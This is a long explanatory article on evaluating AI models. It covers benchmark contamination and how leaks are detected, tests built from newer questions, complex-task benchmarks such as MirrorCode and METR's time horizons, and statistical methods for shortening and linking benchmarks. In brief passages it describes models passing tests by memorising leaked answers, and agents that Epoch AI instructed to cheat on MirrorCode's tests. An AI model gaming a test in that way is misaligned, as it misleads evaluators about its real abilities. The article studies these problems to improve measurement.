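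To search for leaks, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each task and let it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. One grader labelled how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three questioned models could reproduce a solution or details of the task text for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change to a line of code when given only the task's ID.

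This is strong evidence that the tasks had leaked, and OpenAI found it in its own model as well as its competitors'. But the announcement doesn't estimate how many tasks each model had memorised or how many points this added. The two problems also make each other worse, because an unfair test may be almost impossible to pass without having seen the solution.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its checks had found fewer and milder leaks, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249, or 34.1%. If the engineers are right, at least 14 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests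 that were too easy to pass. Models may have passed others by guessing the hidden requirements or by remembering them, and the audit doesn't show how often each happened.

### When detectors disagree

In a recent comparison of detectors, Uppadhyay and colleagues applied STAMP to nine multilingual datasets and seven models. They also used a quiz in which the model sees the original item and four near-copies with a few words changed, and has to pick the original, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table lists some of their results alongside those of earlier studies, which used other methods.

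| Dataset | Models flagged in earlier studies | Model-language pairs flagged by STAMP | Originals recognised in the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (do two sentences mean the same?) | 9 of 10 | 19 of 28 (67.9%) | 32.6% |
| MGSM (maths problems) | – | 35 of 77 (45.5%) | 30.9% |
| Flores (translation) | 7 of 7 | 15 of 1,252 (1.2%) | – |
| Global MMLU (exam questions) | – | 5 of 292 (1.7%) | 17.5% |
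| MILU (exam questions in Indian languages) | – | 0 of 77 (0%) | 21.7% |

The detectors give broadly similar results on PAWS-X but conflicting ones on Flores, partly because the studies counted differently. The earlier studies counted models, while Uppadhyay and colleagues counted model-language pairs. All seven of their models were flagged on Flores in at least one language, so counting every such model as flagged would also give seven out of seven. Only Llama-3.1-8B was in both groups of seven models. Earlier studies had flagged it on Flores, but STAMP flagged it in only 3 of 204 languages.

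The STAMP figure for Flores is also suspiciously low. Uppadhyay and colleagues flagged a pair if its *p*-value was below 0.05, so chance alone should have produced about 63 flags among 1,252 pairs. They found 15. The likely cause is the shortcut that Rastogi and colleagues had warned about. The datasets were already public, so Uppadhyay and colleagues compared the original items with machine-written rewordings. If models assign higher probability to machine-written text, the originals will seem less familiar than they are, and the test will miss leaks. The 1.2% therefore doesn't show that Flores hasn't leaked. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the PAWS-X result, because it would have produced only one or two flags among 28 pairs.

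The quiz also has problems. Uppadhyay and colleagues gave the models the same 100 English maths questions under two dataset names, and one model's recognition rate changed by 23 percentage points. In some languages, the altered copies were so close to the original that hardly any model could have told them apart. The quiz and STAMP can also give conflicting results for the same model. STAMP flagged Tiny-Aya-Global on PAWS-X in all four languages tested, but in the quiz the model picked out only 11.4% of the originals, which is worse than guessing.

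If two detectors that work in different ways both flag a test, that is fairly good evidence that its questions leaked. A negative result is weak evidence that the test is clean, particularly in languages where the software that rewords the questions is less reliable.

### Keeping questions out of the training data

Since detection is unreliable, many testers try to prevent leaks. The easiest precaution is a canary string, a unique sequence of random characters that a benchmark's makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it, and testers can check whether a model can reproduce it. The string works only if developers use it, and it fails when somebody copies a question without it or discusses the answer elsewhere. Password protection, which OpenAI also recommends, stops automatic copying of the file but not of discussions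 about it on other sites.

Private test sets, whose makers never publish the questions and run the test themselves, offer stronger protection. But they require original questions, which brings back most of the construction costs that reuse was meant to avoid. OpenAI makes the same point about GDPval, a set of work tasks that experts wrote privately and trained reviewers grade.

Secrecy also makes a test harder to trust. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, criticise private benchmarks because outsiders can't reproduce the results. Outsiders also can't check the answers for mistakes, as FutureHouse did with the public answers to HLE. The questions may not stay private for long, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

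Rewording a public test takes less work, since a language model can do it in bulk. Rastogi and colleagues found that their rewordings left the ranking of five models unchanged on four benchmarks. But rewording offers limited protection, because a model that has learned the answer to a question still has an advantage when the question is reworded. Changing the facts as well offers more protection, but it can make the answer key wrong, so people have to check the new questions and answers.

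Entirely new questions written by machine also need checking. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had one language model write exam questions from textbooks and another verify them. Experts spent 118 hours inspecting samples from three such tests, at about 24 minutes per question. They found errors in 3% of a random sample on machine learning and in none of the random samples on finance. At $50 an hour, the inspection would cost about $5,900. Testers could repeat the process whenever they suspect a leak. One weakness of this design is that the models that wrote and verified the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among those tested.

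### Using questions newer than the model

A question about something that didn't exist before a model's training cutoff can't have been in its training data. To compare several models, testers need items newer than the latest cutoff among them. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) reports that benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench collect new material from the web and update monthly or weekly, and it describes the new items in such tests as guaranteed to be absent from training data.

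Tan and colleagues point out that a recent publication date doesn't by itself make a test free of material the model saw in training. A new web page may quote an old one, a new program may contain code copied from an earlier project, and a new competition problem may closely resemble a well-known exercise. Developers may also continue training a model after its stated cutoff.

ArxivRoll, a system built by Liang and colleagues, keeps its test questions secret until they have been used. Every six months it turns passages from new papers on the preprint site arXiv into multiple-choice questions, without human question writers. Models must pick the right order for shuffled sentences, the sentences missing from a gap, or the passage that comes next. The team tests models on each set once, then publishes it so that the results can be reproduced, and never uses it again. When the team generated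 the questions 32 times from the same papers, one model's score had a standard deviation of less than one point.

The questions are stable, but it is less clear what they measure. In the first published results, some scores on the four-option ordering task were far below the 25% that guessing would give. Qwen3-14B scored about 5%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 30%. Liang and colleagues limited every answer to 50 tokens, so models that write out their reasoning first probably reached the limit before answering. The margins of error for commercial models were plus or minus 5 to 9 points, too wide to rank most of them.

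Liang and colleagues also try to measure how much public benchmarks overstate a model's ability. For each subject, they compare its score on a public test with its score on the private one, and compute

$$2 \times \frac{\text{public} - \text{private}}{\text{public} + \text{private}}$$

so a model with 80% on the public test and 40% on the private one gets 0.67. But putting sentences in order may simply be harder than answering exam questions, in which case an uncontaminated model would get a positive score too. Differences between models are more informative than the number itself. Even the freshness of the questions is doubtful for some models. The set seems from its label to date from late 2024, yet the team used it on models released in 2025, which may have trained on the source papers.

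*Uncheatable Eval* does away with questions and answer keys altogether. Tan and colleagues collect new fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code, and measure how well a model predicts the text. Better prediction allows stronger compression, because a coding program can give shorter codes to more probable tokens. The score is the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

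$$\mathrm{CR} = 100 \times \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{8n}$$

where *n* is the length of the text in bytes and each byte has eight bits. The July 2026 edition used 7,000 samples and 80 models. Among the 25 in the main results, the best compressed the text to 6.0% of its size and the worst to 9.9%. Lower rates went with higher MMLU scores, so compression does seem to reflect something useful. It is also very easy to renew. But it needs token probabilities, and it can't show whether a model follows instructions or completes a task.

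Each edition of a self-renewing test may be harder or easier than the last, so a higher score doesn't prove that models have improved. To find out, testers have to run older models on the new edition. Running 20 older models would cost $3,800 at the agent leaderboard's $190 average, but $520,000 at the $26,000 that a single run on ARC-AGI-3 can cost. Self-renewing tests therefore suit short questions much better than long agent tasks.

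### Why people's recorded answers can leak too

Data on human behaviour can also leak into training data, even though nobody recorded them as test answers. Pollsters publish their results, researchers describe their experiments in papers, and journalists repeat the most striking figures. If a survey found that 70% of a group chose one option, that figure may be in a model's training data. Testers who ask the model to predict the response distribution would then be measuring its memory.

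Even a small amount of text can be detected in a model's training data. Rastogi and colleagues trained a model on 3.3 billion tokens that included reworded abstracts of 500 conference papers, about 105,000 tokens, and STAMP detected the abstracts with near certainty. Detection doesn't prove that the model could have stated the papers' findings, but researchers usually report their main results in abstracts, and a well-known experiment will also appear in textbooks, lectures and news articles.

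The usual remedies work less well for survey questions. Rewording a maths problem leaves the answer unchanged, but people may answer a reworded survey question differently, so the recorded distribution may no longer be a valid answer key. A newer survey helps only if opinions have changed. If 70% agreed last year and 71% agree now, a model that has memorised the old figure will do very well on the new one. Reusing the old figure is a good way to predict public opinion, but it is little evidence that the model can anticipate people's reactions to something new.

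Leaks also matter when testers use the same records to study a model's propensities. A model that recognises a famous experiment on risk-taking, for example, may give the textbook rational answer but behave differently when a similar choice comes up in ordinary use. Unpublished records avoid much of this problem, but testers have to find someone willing to share them. Testers can also run new experiments, though the results can leak early too.

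## Why complex tasks are worth testing, and how existing work supplies them

A leaked answer helps most on short questions, where a model can earn full marks by recalling a letter or number. It should help less on a complex task, which has many interdependent steps, feedback along the way, and a result that someone can check. Debugging a large program is a typical example, because each fix may reveal a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A long list of short problems isn't complex in this sense. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

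Supporters hope that complex tasks cover a wider range of difficulty than short questions, resemble real work, and can't be passed by remembering one answer.

### How long tasks separate models

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result. The model then succeeds with probability *p*<sup>n</sup>. Two models that get 99% and 99.9% of steps right score almost the same on one-step questions. On a 100-step task, the first succeeds about 37% of the time and the second about 90%.

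Feedback changes this calculation. If the model notices and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes, its chance of success becomes

$$\big(1-(1-p)(1-c)\big)^n$$

so a model that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine mistakes in ten does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Real steps vary in difficulty and aren't independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. But it explains why a long task can reveal whether a model notices when its work is going wrong, which a short question can hardly test.

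Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, looked for such differences in eight open models with 7 to 72 billion weights. They compared two large sets of questions, MMLU and the reasoning collection BBH, with seven multi-turn games. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other guesses it. Larger models did better on both kinds of test, but their lead was much bigger on most of the games. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, scored similarly on the questions but very differently on several games.

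This is decent evidence that games reveal differences that question sets miss. It is weaker evidence that games rank models more reliably, because Momentè and colleagues compared scores by their ratio. By that measure, the gap between 2% and 6% (a ratio of 3) looks larger than the gap between 60% and 90% (a ratio of 1.5), though the second is much easier to tell from chance. The researchers also had the models answer without writing out any reasoning, which differs from how people use current models.

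The same team used tests of separate mental skills to find out what the games measure. Causal and logical reasoning correlated with results on both questions and games, while working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the games. Momentè and colleagues call this analysis speculative, and it covers only eight models. Eight models form 28 pairs, and a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if two tests rank at least 23 of those pairs in the same order. Comparing 11 skills with two kinds of test gives 22 correlations, so about one would look significant by chance. Larger models also tend to be better at most things, which makes tests correlate even when they have no skill in common.

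An existing game comes with rules, a scoring system and often several difficulty settings, so testers avoid the months of design that ARC-AGI-3's new games required. It can still saturate quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best models had gone from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty within six months. When this happens, testers can move to a harder setting, which takes much less work than writing a new test.

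### Complex tasks and real work

A task that takes days looks more like a job than a multiple-choice question does, but testers usually pick tasks that a program can check, and most jobs include plenty of work that a program can't check. METR describes its own tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as much "cleaner" than paid work. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas an employee has to deal with other people and partly stated goals. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

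Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. An earlier round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. That is a small sample from one research organisation, but the same models do extremely well on long programming tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain the contrast.

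Training probably explains part of it. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and testers also find those tasks easiest to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this as a reason the faster progress it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to other work. METR has also started to test judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

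A model's performance on a complex task with a checkable result is good evidence of how it will perform on other work with checkable results. That includes a lot of valuable work, especially in software, but a tester who wants to know whether a model could replace a research assistant needs different tasks.

### What finished work supplies

A single piece of finished work can supply a task, its answer key and some record of what people achieved, as three benchmarks show.

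| Benchmark | Task | Answer key | Human reference | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | A past bug report or request, with the code as it then stood | The project's tests | The fix that developers accepted | Working time and failure rate of people |
| MLE-bench | An old machine-learning contest | Correct answers for held-back data | The contest's leaderboard | Equal conditions for people and models |
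| MirrorCode | A program to rebuild | The original program's output | The original program | Measured human time |

The accepted fix in SWE-bench proves that somebody could do the task, but not that the bug report contained enough information, because the developer knew the project and could ask colleagues. This is one way a reused task can end up with the unfair tests that OpenAI found. The public fix could also leak. SWE-bench has no real human score either, since every developer's fix passes only because Jimenez and colleagues discarded the ones that didn't. The dates on a bug report and its fix don't show how long the work took, because the gap includes nights, weekends and waiting for a reviewer.

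MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, has a better human reference. It uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate prediction program for a dataset. For example, teams might receive labelled medical images and have to predict the labels of new ones. The model trains its own prediction program, and the testers work out where its score would have ranked on the original leaderboard and whether it would have won a medal. Some contests attracted thousands of teams, far more people than a benchmark's makers could afford to pay.

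But the model and the human teams didn't compete on equal terms. Contestants often had months, while the standard set-up gives the model 24 hours, and the model may have newer software than anyone had at the time. Kaggle usually keeps its hidden answers private, so OpenAI had to split the public data again for many contests, which means the model and the humans were scored on different test data. Medals also vary in difficulty. A bronze requires a place in the top 40% of a small contest but the top 10% of a very large one. A medal is therefore a rougher comparison with humans than it sounds, though it still gives more information about human performance than a pass on SWE-bench does.

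### Rebuilding a program without its source code

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, released with METR in June 2026, in which a model has to rebuild an existing command-line program. The model gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It can run the program to learn what the documentation leaves out, such as what happens when a file is missing. It then writes its own version, without internet access, in a programming language the testers choose. The 25 programs include file utilities, cryptography tools, bioinformatics software and programming language interpreters.

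The testers give the original program and the new one the same input, and the new program's output and error messages must match the original's exactly. Each program has hundreds to thousands of these tests, which Epoch AI drew from the original developers' tests, real-world data and cases written with a language model's help. The model can check its work against some of the tests while working, but Epoch AI hides 34% of them on average so that a model can't pass by storing the visible answers in a table. Scoring takes place in a separate environment without the original program, so the new program can't call it. When Epoch AI instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current software.

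The original program gives the right output for any input, so testers can keep adding test cases without paying experts to work out the answers. However, exact matching suits only programs that always give the same output for the same input, and it doesn't measure whether the new code is fast or readable. The benchmark was also not quick to make. Adamczewski, its lead developer, said on Epoch AI's podcast that he was the main person on the project with much engineering experience, and that three engineers would have sped it up a lot.

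Adamczewski chose this kind of task because its difficulty can grow with the size of the program, from ten lines of code to the tens of millions in the Linux kernel. The released programs cover only part of that range. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, lists the bioinformatics toolkit gotree (16,000 lines), Apple's configuration language Pkl (61,000), and qsv_select (87,000). Line count is a poor guide to difficulty, though, since qsv_select only selects and reorders columns in a table.

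Before the release, Adamczewski said the hardest program that AI could definitely rebuild was an implementation of CommonMark, a standard for turning Markdown, a simple way of formatting text, into web pages. The reference implementation has about 16,000 lines of C. He guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need multiple weeks to rebuild it, but called this "extremely speculative". The best models couldn't yet finish the hardest programs, such as Pkl, but by the release Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt Pkl too.

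In the released results, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. Models struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also had trouble with part of a mathematics package and an email authentication library. Counting a program as solved after one perfect run is generous, because a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten. But the 100% threshold is very strict. Gotree counts as unsolved even though its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command for date annotations.

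Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week, which would make the model about 6 to 49 times as fast. The range is wide because nobody timed a person doing the task. MirrorCode therefore gives good evidence of what a model can build, but only a rough estimate of the human work it represents.

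Complex tasks also need larger budgets. Many programming benchmarks allow about $1 to $10 of computing per task, which would stop a model long before it had rebuilt gotree. One of the largest MirrorCode runs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs and allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Its scores aren't comparable with the original results, which used different programs and limits.

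The programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training and may be reproducing it from memory. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several that showed none and failed on others that did. It concludes that memorisation doesn't dominate the results but may contribute to them.

That conclusion seems right, but the memorised programs may also have been harder, in which case failure on them is weak evidence of how much memory helps. Like a masked-item test, the screen could also miss a model that remembers how a program is organised but not its exact text. Asking for a new version in a different language makes copying harder, but a remembered design would still help. At least a model can't pass by recalling one fact, because its version has to behave correctly in hundreds or thousands of tests.

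A similar benchmark, *ProgramBench* (2026), instructs the model to work only from the program's behaviour and documentation, even if it recognises the program, but no software can stop a model from using what it remembers. Even so, the highest score on Mercor's 100-task *ProgramBench* leaderboard was 4.3% in August 2026. Some of the programs are huge, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The model also gets no example tests, unlike in MirrorCode, so a hidden test may depend on behaviour that it never thought to try. This difference in feedback probably explains part of the gap between scores on the two benchmarks, and a reader who saw only one of them would badly misjudge what models can rebuild.

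### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR puts different tasks on one scale by using human working time. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln H - \ln t)\big)$$

where *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in the capability formula earlier, *t* is the human time for the task, and *β* is a number for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If *H* is four hours and *β* is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon isn't how long the model works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

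The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year.

Months before that report, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a task guessed to need 80 to 680 hours of human work. The two results are compatible because a horizon describes average success across many kinds of task, while gotree is one program. MirrorCode also lets the model compare its work with a running original at any time, and few real projects offer feedback that good. Finally, the estimate of human time for gotree may be too high.

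Measurement becomes harder as models improve, because testers need longer tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an earlier set of 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's tasks at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with this set. The harder tasks in the November report partly solve this problem, but models will soon outgrow them too if the trend continues.

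People also have to do the new tasks, which quickly becomes expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. If the horizon rises tenfold in the next year, to 270 hours, testing the same number of tasks at the new length would take 27,000 hours and cost more than $8 million at that rate. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that the original method will eventually not be worth continuing, partly because few jobs of more than 16 hours are self-contained. As one alternative, it mentions having AI judges estimate how long a task would take a person, after checking the judges against known times.

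The human times on METR's existing tasks are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts, and uses estimates for some tasks that it couldn't time reliably. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

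Human time isn't a perfect measure of difficulty for a model either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily outside that range. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore added much less difficulty than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

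### The price of having few tasks

A benchmark of complex tasks usually has few of them, because each one takes so long to prepare and run. This makes the scores noisy. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 20 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 72%. If two models each attempted a different set of 20 such tasks, their pass rates would have to differ by about 31 points to be significantly different. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 625 tasks, which is easy with multiple-choice questions but hardly possible with programs that take weeks to rebuild.

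Repeating the same tasks reduces the standard error less than adding new ones. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have a 50% success rate, running all 20 tasks six times lowers the standard error only from 11.2 points to 9.5. Running 120 different tasks once each would lower it to 4.6 with the same number of runs.

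MirrorCode's leaderboard has the same limitation. Fifteen programs in two languages, with three attempts at each, make 90 runs per model. At a 50% success rate, the standard error would be 5.3 points if all 90 results were independent, but 12.9 points if the six runs on each program always had the same result. The true figure should be in between. A tester who only wants to know which model does better on those 15 programs can add more runs, but measuring how well a model rebuilds programs in general requires more programs.

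## Getting more out of tests that already exist

Complex tasks are scarce, but testers have plenty of short questions and records of how hundreds of models answered them. Without writing new questions, they can apply statistical methods to those records to shorten a test, compare models that never took the same one, or estimate how people would rate a chatbot. Most of these methods come from item response theory, a set of formulas that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

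### From right answers to an ability

A percentage score depends on which items the tester happened to choose. Item response theory separates the ability of the test-taker from the properties of the items. For the chance of a correct answer, its common two-parameter form uses the capability formula from the first section:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a*, the sharpness of the curve, is called the item's discrimination.

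If an item has *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and a model has ability *θ* = 1, the exponent is −1 × (1 − 2) = 1, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.718), or about 27%. A model with an ability of 2 would have a 50% chance, and one with an ability of 3 would have a 73% chance. If the item's discrimination *a* were 3, the three chances would be 5%, 50% and 95%, so the item would separate the models much better.

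Software estimates these numbers from a table of which models got which items right, by searching for the values that make those results most probable. The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so testers have to set them by convention. For example, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions.

Once the items' parameters are known, evaluating a new model only requires estimating its ability. Suppose the model answers items of difficulty 0 and 1 correctly and misses one of difficulty 2, all with *a* = 1. The best estimate is the ability at which the formula's probabilities of a correct answer on the three items add up to two, which is about 1.8 (0.86 + 0.69 + 0.45 = 2.00). The formula then gives the model a 23% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 3 that it has never attempted. Three items are far too few for a reliable estimate,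 but the same calculation works with a hundred.

If two models answer the same equally discriminating items and get the same number right, the method assigns them the same ability, even if one got harder items right. Difficulty matters when the models answered different items.

### Estimating an MMLU score from 100 items

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used this idea to shrink MMLU from about 14,000 scored items to 100. They took public records of 395 models' answers and fitted the formula to three-quarters of the models. Their version estimates several abilities for each model instead of one, since a model may be good at law and poor at physics.

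They then sorted the items into 100 clusters with similar fitted numbers and kept the item nearest the centre of each. A new model answers only those 100. The software estimates its abilities from the answers and predicts its chance of success on each of the other 13,900 items. If the model gets 70 of the 100 right and the predictions for the rest average 66%, the estimated score is

$$\frac{70 + 0.66 \times 13{,}900}{14{,}000} \approx 66\%$$

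Almost all of that number is predicted. To guard against bad predictions, the final estimate blends it with the share of the 100 items the model got right, weighting each item by the size of its cluster.

On the models that Polo and colleagues held back, the average error was about 2 percentage points and almost never exceeded 4. By comparison, the average error from a random sample of 100 items would be nearly 4 points for a model whose true score is 65%.

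Later results were less favourable, especially for stronger models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. In one experiment, the known models and the new ones came from the same mix. In the other, the methods learned from the weakest half of the models and estimated the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points with 100 items.

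| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks estimator | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The regression learned how weak models' results on the sample related to their full scores, and that relationship did not hold for strong models. The method in the last row also predicts the new model's answers from those of older models, but it measures the prediction error on the items the new model answered and corrects the average for that error. When the new models were stronger, it was the only method that still beat plain random sampling on average, by a small margin.

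The tinyBenchmarks estimator lost its advantage on stronger models but didn't fail badly. Polo and colleagues had warned that a rapid rise in capabilities could cause such errors and recommended refitting the items regularly. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is harsher than ordinary use, because testers normally have results from some fairly strong models.

The tinyBenchmarks estimator has a modest advantage over random sampling, even on similar models. In Zhang and colleagues' averages, the estimator with 100 items had the same 2.1-point error as 200 random items. So most of the 140-fold reduction in items on MMLU comes from accepting an error of a few points, which random sampling also allows. Item selection and prediction roughly halve the number of items again.

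An error of 2 points may also be too large for comparing rival models. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models must be on the full test before a short version ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 MMLU items, the gap had to be 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 for random sampling. Random sampling became competitive at about 250 items, and at 500 the required gap was 2 points for both. When they compared 32 models of the same size on 25 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, about half of the pairs were too close for any method to rank reliably. A short test is therefore useful for checking a model repeatedly during training, but not for choosing between two similar models.

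### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

The same formula can link benchmarks that different models took. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *C*<sub>m</sub> is the capability of model *m*, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, *α*<sub>b</sub> is the steepness of its curve, and *σ* is the same S-shaped function as before.

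For example, suppose all curves have a steepness of 1. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 73%, so B is one unit more capable. On a hard benchmark, B scores only 50% and model C scores 73%, so C is one unit above B and two above A. A and C never took the same test, so the comparison between them depends entirely on B. This reliance on shared models is why Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

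They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, at 0 and its steepness at 1. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, has a capability of 2.65. The formula predicts that these models will score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with the same steepness but a difficulty of 2.1, their predicted scores would differ by 26 points instead of 10.

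Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it says combines 41 benchmarks. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the index has a different scale, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium effort) at 150.

One way to check the scale is to see whether it predicts something outside the fitted scores. Capability tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an *R*² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5 for 13 months after October 2025, and converting it with their formula, gives a time horizon of about 27 hours. METR reported up to 27 hours in November 2026. This is a good result for a method that ran no new tests, but the match is partly luck, since the uncertainty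 in the trend allows anything from 18 to 44 hours and METR had changed its tasks.

The method is less reliable at detecting changes in the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, but in simulations without any acceleration, their procedure wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

The units are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores. It is therefore safer to claim that one model is ahead of another than to claim that the leader's margin has doubled since last year.

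A single number also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that two numbers per model capture most of the pattern in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The first is roughly general capability, and the second separates models by domain, with coding and long documents at one end and web research and competition mathematics at the other.

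This regularity lets testers skip some runs. Using results on five benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, HLE, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted models' other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. In a stricter test on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release, the median error was 4.83 points. Different testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points, so these predictions are about as accurate as the published scores allow. But half of the errors are larger than the median, and a predicted score can't reveal a weakness that similar models didn't have. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that a benchmark isn't unnecessary just because its scores can be predicted.

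### A scale set by schoolchildren

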